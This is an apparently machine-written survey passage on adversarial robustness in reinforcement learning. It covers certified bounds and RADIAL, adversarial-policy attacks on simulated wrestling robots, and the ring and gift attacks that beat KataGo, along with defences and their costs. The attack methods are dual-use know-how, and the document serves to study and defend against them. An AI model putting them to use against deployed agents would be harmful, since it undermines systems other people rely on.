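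ATLA and PA-ATLA, which train an adversary alongside the agent, need twice as many training steps and have worked only with on-policy algorithms such as PPO and A2C, according to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). These algorithms learn from the current policy's own recent play and cannot reuse a store of old experience as DQN does. Judging by its title, the paper proposes an off-policy method instead. PA-ATLA reduces the training burden somewhat by converging faster than ATLA. With half the usual training on Ant, it still had a return of 2,403 under PA-AD, while ATLA's was −18.

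### Proving that no perturbation works

All these results depend on how thoroughly someone searched for damaging perturbations. A certificate replaces that search with a calculation that covers every permitted perturbation. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes lower and upper bounds on each value in the network, layer by layer.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and two hidden units:

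h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

Suppose the Q-value of "up" exceeds that of "down" by h₂ − h₁. Without an attack, this difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent goes up. The table shows what happens when an attacker can change both inputs.

| Quantity | Range at ε = 0.1 | Range at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
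| h₂ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Lead of "up" | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

At ε = 0.1, the lead can't fall below 0.2, so no perturbation can make the agent go down. At ε = 0.2, the calculated lower bound is −0.2, which doesn't rule out a successful attack. But no attack would work there either, because the lowest lead that any single pair of inputs can produce is 0.2, at x₂ = 0.1. For the lead to reach −0.2, x₁ would have to be 0.3 when the network computes h₂ and 0.7 when it computes h₁. Interval bounds ignore the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs, so they are often too loose. The convex relaxations that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 account for some of these dependencies, and an efficient version takes about three times as long as an ordinary pass through the network.

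*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* introduced RADIAL, which builds bounds of this kind into training by adding a second term to the ordinary loss of DQN, A3C or PPO. In one version, the term is an upper bound on the loss under any permitted perturbation. In another, it measures how much the ranges of possible outputs for different actions overlap. If the lowest possible Q-value of the preferred action is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the agent's choice.

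Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain certificates. It averages a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input. Neighbouring inputs have nearly the same noisy copies, so the average can change only slowly as the input changes. The amount of noise determines how slowly.

Unlike gradient masking, a certificate doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. The attacker can have the weights, train an adversary for a year or try every input within the certified bound, and the action will still not change. Masking can't produce a certificate. Defensive distillation masked the gradient by making logits about 100 times larger. The same scaling would change the range at ε = 0.2 from [−0.2, 1.2] to [−20, 120], and the action would remain uncertified.

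Zhang and colleagues measured the share of an agent's actions that they could certify at ε = 1/255. The share was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner for the DQN agents trained with bounds. It was zero for ordinary agents and for agents trained with a gradient search. One of the latter, the Pong agent that kept its perfect score under PGD, may well have been robust, but nobody could prove it.

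### From certified actions to a certified return

On Pong, the certificates for single steps together guarantee that an attacker can't change the return of the whole game. If no perturbation can change the first action, the game reaches the same second state as it would have without an attacker. If the second action is certified too, the game reaches the same third state, and so on to the end.

The argument fails at the first uncertified step, because an attacker might change the action there and lead the agent into states it never visits in normal play. The defender must then check every possible branch. If an episode has n uncertified steps with m possible actions each, there are mⁿ games to check, so twenty steps with two actions each give more than a million. This is infeasible for the RoadRunner agent, since more than half of its actions were uncertified. Even on Pong, the guarantee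 covers only the tested starting positions.

Continuous actions are harder still. The bounds can show how much a robot's action could change at most, but turning that into a limit on lost reward requires a similar bound on the physics. Zhang and colleagues did not solve this, but noted that it may be feasible for very simple tasks, such as balancing a pendulum.

Results under the PA-AD attack give some idea of how agents behave when few of their actions are certified. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested PA-AD on trained agents supplied by the designers of these defences. On BankHeist, where almost every action was certified, the agent of Zhang and colleagues scored 1,237 with or without the attack. The agent kept most of its score on RoadRunner despite the low certification rate there, scoring 46,440 without an attack, 40,422 under PGD and 38,652 under PA-AD.

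The results for RADIAL agents on RoadRunner depended on ε and on the algorithm.

| Agent | ε | No attack | PGD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL with DQN | 1/255 | 39,102 | 41,824 | 38,214 |
| RADIAL with DQN | 3/255 | 39,102 | 9,808 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL with A3C | 3/255 | 30,854 | 30,198 | 29,768 |

RADIAL's designers had reported high scores for both kinds of agent at 3/255, but PA-AD removed almost all of the DQN agent's score at that limit. The DQN agent also showed a possible sign of masking at 3/255, because random noise cut its score to 23,766 while two gradient attacks other than PGD left it at 35,598 and 39,866. A poor objective could also explain this, as it did for Ant.

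The agents in these Atari defences also had an easier task than those in the earlier attacks, because they saw one frame at a time instead of four, and Zhang and colleagues allowed at most six actions. On the usual version of BankHeist, PA-AD at 3/255 reduced an ordinary A2C agent's score from 1,228 to 284 and a PA-ATLA agent's score from 1,076 to 757.

### What robustness costs and what it leaves out

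Agents trained to resist perturbation can perform worse when there is no attack, and the size of the loss varies widely. Training with bounds lowered the Freeway score from 34 to 30. On HalfCheetah, the 2020 regulariser roughly halved the return without an attack, from 7,117 to 3,632, although the agent kept 3,028 under the worst attack in the 2021 tests. Strengthening the regulariser's penalty beyond a point hurts the agent without protecting it. On Hopper, the strongest setting reduced the normal return to 1,436, and no setting matched ATLA under attack. On Humanoid, however, hardening raised the return even without an attack. Humanoid has 376 inputs and is difficult to train, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped the agent learn.

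The values of ε in these experiments are small, and even a change of 3/255 is hard to see. A printed patch like those that fooled robot models changes some pixels far more, so a certificate for changes of one grey level does not cover it.

Resistance to small, chosen changes does not carry over to larger, ordinary ones either. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) altered the brightness and contrast of Atari frames, rotated them and added compression artefacts, without tailoring the changes to any agent's network. Ordinary agents withstood these changes better than agents hardened with RADIAL or with the regulariser of Zhang and colleagues. An attacker who can brighten the whole image may therefore do more damage to a hardened agent than to an ordinary one, without using its gradient or a learned adversary.

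## Simulated wrestlers and Go programs beaten by an opponent's moves

Most of the attackers so far changed the agent's observations directly, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. A pedestrian can walk into view of a car's camera but can't edit the image. A trader can send orders that show up in another firm's market data but can't alter anyone else's orders. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker who could influence observations only through its own actions could still make a well-trained agent fail. They trained each opponent to beat one particular agent by its moves alone, and called these opponents adversarial policies.

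### Training an opponent against a frozen agent

The attacks targeted simulated robots that other researchers had trained and published. Each robot observes the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

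The targets had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, in pairs, with each agent playing randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the targets and gave the attacker no access to their weights or internal values, so it could only play against a target and see what it did.

A frozen target is part of the attacker's environment, as it was for the learned adversaries that altered the target's observations, but here the target sees the true state and the attacker controls only its own robot's movements.

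Gleave and colleagues trained the attacker with PPO, giving it a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. Training took 20 million steps, between 1.5% and 2.9% of the target's training, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial policy won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It lay contorted on the ground throughout, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the adversarial policy also stayed on the ground and beat the typical target more often than the normal opponents did.

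Falling over loses a sumo match, so in Sumo Humans the adversarial policy knelt in the middle of the ring. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the adversarial policy won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. It also did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker does better when it controls more of the target's input, since 24 numbers describe a humanoid opponent's joints and only 15 describe an ant's. This fits the way small perturbations add up across many inputs, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

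### Blinding the runner

The adversarial blocker won through what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way. To test this, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing the numbers for its opponent's position with constants typical of the start of a game. Blinding the runner raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker.

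An opponent that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and both sumo games, so strange observations alone were not enough to beat these agents. As with pixel perturbations, the attacker had to find particular inputs, which it did by learning from wins and losses.

The researchers then continued the runner's training against the adversarial policy, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Another runner, trained against both kinds of opponent, did better, though the normal blocker beat it 57% of the time, up from 48%. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversarial policies won at least as often as the first one had, but by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Retraining seems to have reduced the runner's confusion without teaching it to step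 around an obstacle.

### A Go program the attacker could query

The robots played below human level, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that these attacks can also beat strong agents. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

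KataGo also learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that without search, KataGo plays like one of Europe's top 100 players, and that with 4,096 visits it plays much better than any human.

The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but it had no access to the weights and took no gradients through the network. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers chose this restriction, which meant they had to start the adversarial policy from random weights.

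The adversarial policy also searches before it moves, and it queries KataGo's network to predict the replies. Suppose a risky move wins unless KataGo finds the one correct answer, and KataGo's network gives that answer a probability of 10%. An ordinary search that assumes good play would reject the move. The adversary's search gives it about a 90% chance of winning and ranks it above a sound move with a 30% chance. The attacker made these queries during the test games as well as in training.

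An untrained adversarial policy would lose every game to KataGo and learn slowly, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did no searching. Each time the policy won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or allowed KataGo more search.

The first adversarial policy won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The policy led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the policy lost all 1,000 games.

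They repeated the attack on the patched program. This took 2,223 GPU-days, which was 14% of KataGo's training compute by their estimate and 10% by a later one. The table shows the results for the second adversarial policy, which used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Early passing | Games | Adversarial policy's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Forbidden | 1,048 | 100 |
| 4,096 | Forbidden | 1,052 | 95.7 |
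| 4,096 | Allowed | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1 million | Allowed | 50 | 82 |
| 10 million | Allowed | 50 | 72 |

Search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversarial policy gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, so it did not win by looking further ahead.

### A ring of stones

The second adversarial policy leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human player would capture the small group first, which makes the ring safe. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often lowers this estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

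The adversarial policy loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. General skill at Go therefore does not predict who wins when the two programs play each other.

People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the game records and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For comparison, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026. The newspaper describes the deciding game as calm play for territory, and Shin said he still wasn't confident of beating the program consistently with that head start.

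Without further training, the adversarial policy won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and a player of its strength should win almost no games against such programs. Human players were much better at transferring the attack, and have used it to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

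### Three ways to defend a Go program

The ring attack looks easy to fix because a person can explain the defence to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversarial policies against each defended program, again without using that program's gradients.

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, has started from positions where a ring attack is under way. This soon stopped the original adversarial policy, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at 32 visits.

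The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversarial policy, then trained the adversarial policy against the improved KataGo.

For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety using a local rule that fails on large rings. With 32,768 visits, the new program played at about the level of the best humans.

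The table shows win rates for the new attacks. The last column compares the total compute behind each adversarial policy with the target's.

| Defended program | Attack | Target's visits | Attack's wins (%) | Attack's compute (% of target's) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27 | 13 |
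| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4 | 5 |
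| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though it trained under the rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

After nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat every adversarial policy from the earlier rounds, but an adversary could still defeat it with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues found the differences between the rings subtle, and a human defends against all of them in the same way. The training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original network won 66% of games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

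The defence had some effect when KataGo searched more deeply. The separately trained adversarial policy won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo had remained effective with deeper search.

The 467% figure for the transformer is high mainly because that network had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attack started from the original adversarial policy, and adapting it took about 409 more GPU-days. Before it was adapted, that policy already won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct the mistakes they share. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer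 networks and reported better recognition of rings. Tseng and colleagues describe that hybrid as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable.

### Later attacks on other games

An attacker learns little about which moves worked from a win or loss at the end of each game. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that this makes training inefficient in games such as Sumo Humans. Its method uses a language model to write rewards aimed at the target's weaknesses, and concentrates training on the moments when a mistake would harm the target most.

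*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which an agent does badly. It trains no opponent and, again, uses no gradient. The search should take much less compute than an attack like the one on KataGo, but it doesn't produce an opponent that can bring those situations about.

Results from a card game also suggest that ordinary matches are a poor test of robustness. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), two agents closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against opponents trained to beat them. The comparison used only one such training run per defence, so some of the gap may be luck.

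### True observations and zero-sum games

Adversarial policies show that an attacker can find a serious weakness from rewards alone. The robot experiments are the clearest evidence, because the attacker had nothing else to learn from. The attack on KataGo also used the network's output for millions of positions, which gave it much more information but still no gradient. None of these attackers had a gradient, so the results don't show how much one would have helped.

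The results also provide little evidence about small perturbations. These attacks have no perturbation size ε because they don't alter the target's observations. The opponent's robot or stones are where the target observes them, and KataGo receives the correct board but evaluates it wrongly. Securing the camera feed or certifying an agent against changes of one grey level would not prevent this kind of failure.

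All the games above are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. A perfect player who takes each side equally often would win at least half of such games against any opponent, so a 97% loss rate proves that KataGo makes large mistakes. Driving is different, because even a perfect driver can't always avoid someone determined to crash into them.

In cooperative games, an attacker can lower the score just by refusing to help, which reveals nothing about the target. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents an attack that was designed to rule out such sabotage and still exposed weaknesses. In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with the adversarial partner.

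### Updating the target or limiting access

These attacks need a very large number of games against a target that doesn't change. A defender could therefore try to change the target often or limit how many games anyone can play against it.

Gleave and colleagues justify assuming a fixed target by arguing that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. But KataGo was updated, and each update defeated the existing adversarial policy. Adapting the attack to the May 2023 network took 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the original attack. The developer later added positions from two newer attacks to KataGo's training. Starting from the May 2023 adversarial policy, Tseng and colleagues needed only about 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network in most games. Occasional updates thus forced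 the attacker to keep training, but the compute required did not rise steadily.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a target might be harder to beat if it learned while the attacker was still training, but they did not test this. They also suggest replacing plain self-play with training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods that have worked for the board game Stratego.

Limiting access to the target would hinder these attacks. The robot attack needed 20 million steps against its target, so a strict cap on games would have stopped it. The Go attack needed the output of KataGo's network at every stage of its search. Without that output, the attacker would have to train a model to imitate KataGo's moves. Wang and colleagues expect this to take more than the tens of millions of steps that other researchers needed to imitate simpler robot controllers.

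An attacker can practise on a different program from the one they want to beat. The researcher who beat the KataGo bot on the public server didn't have its network's output or many of its games to study, and other players beat FineArt although its owner had never released it. They had all learned the attack from games against a copy of KataGo that anyone can download.
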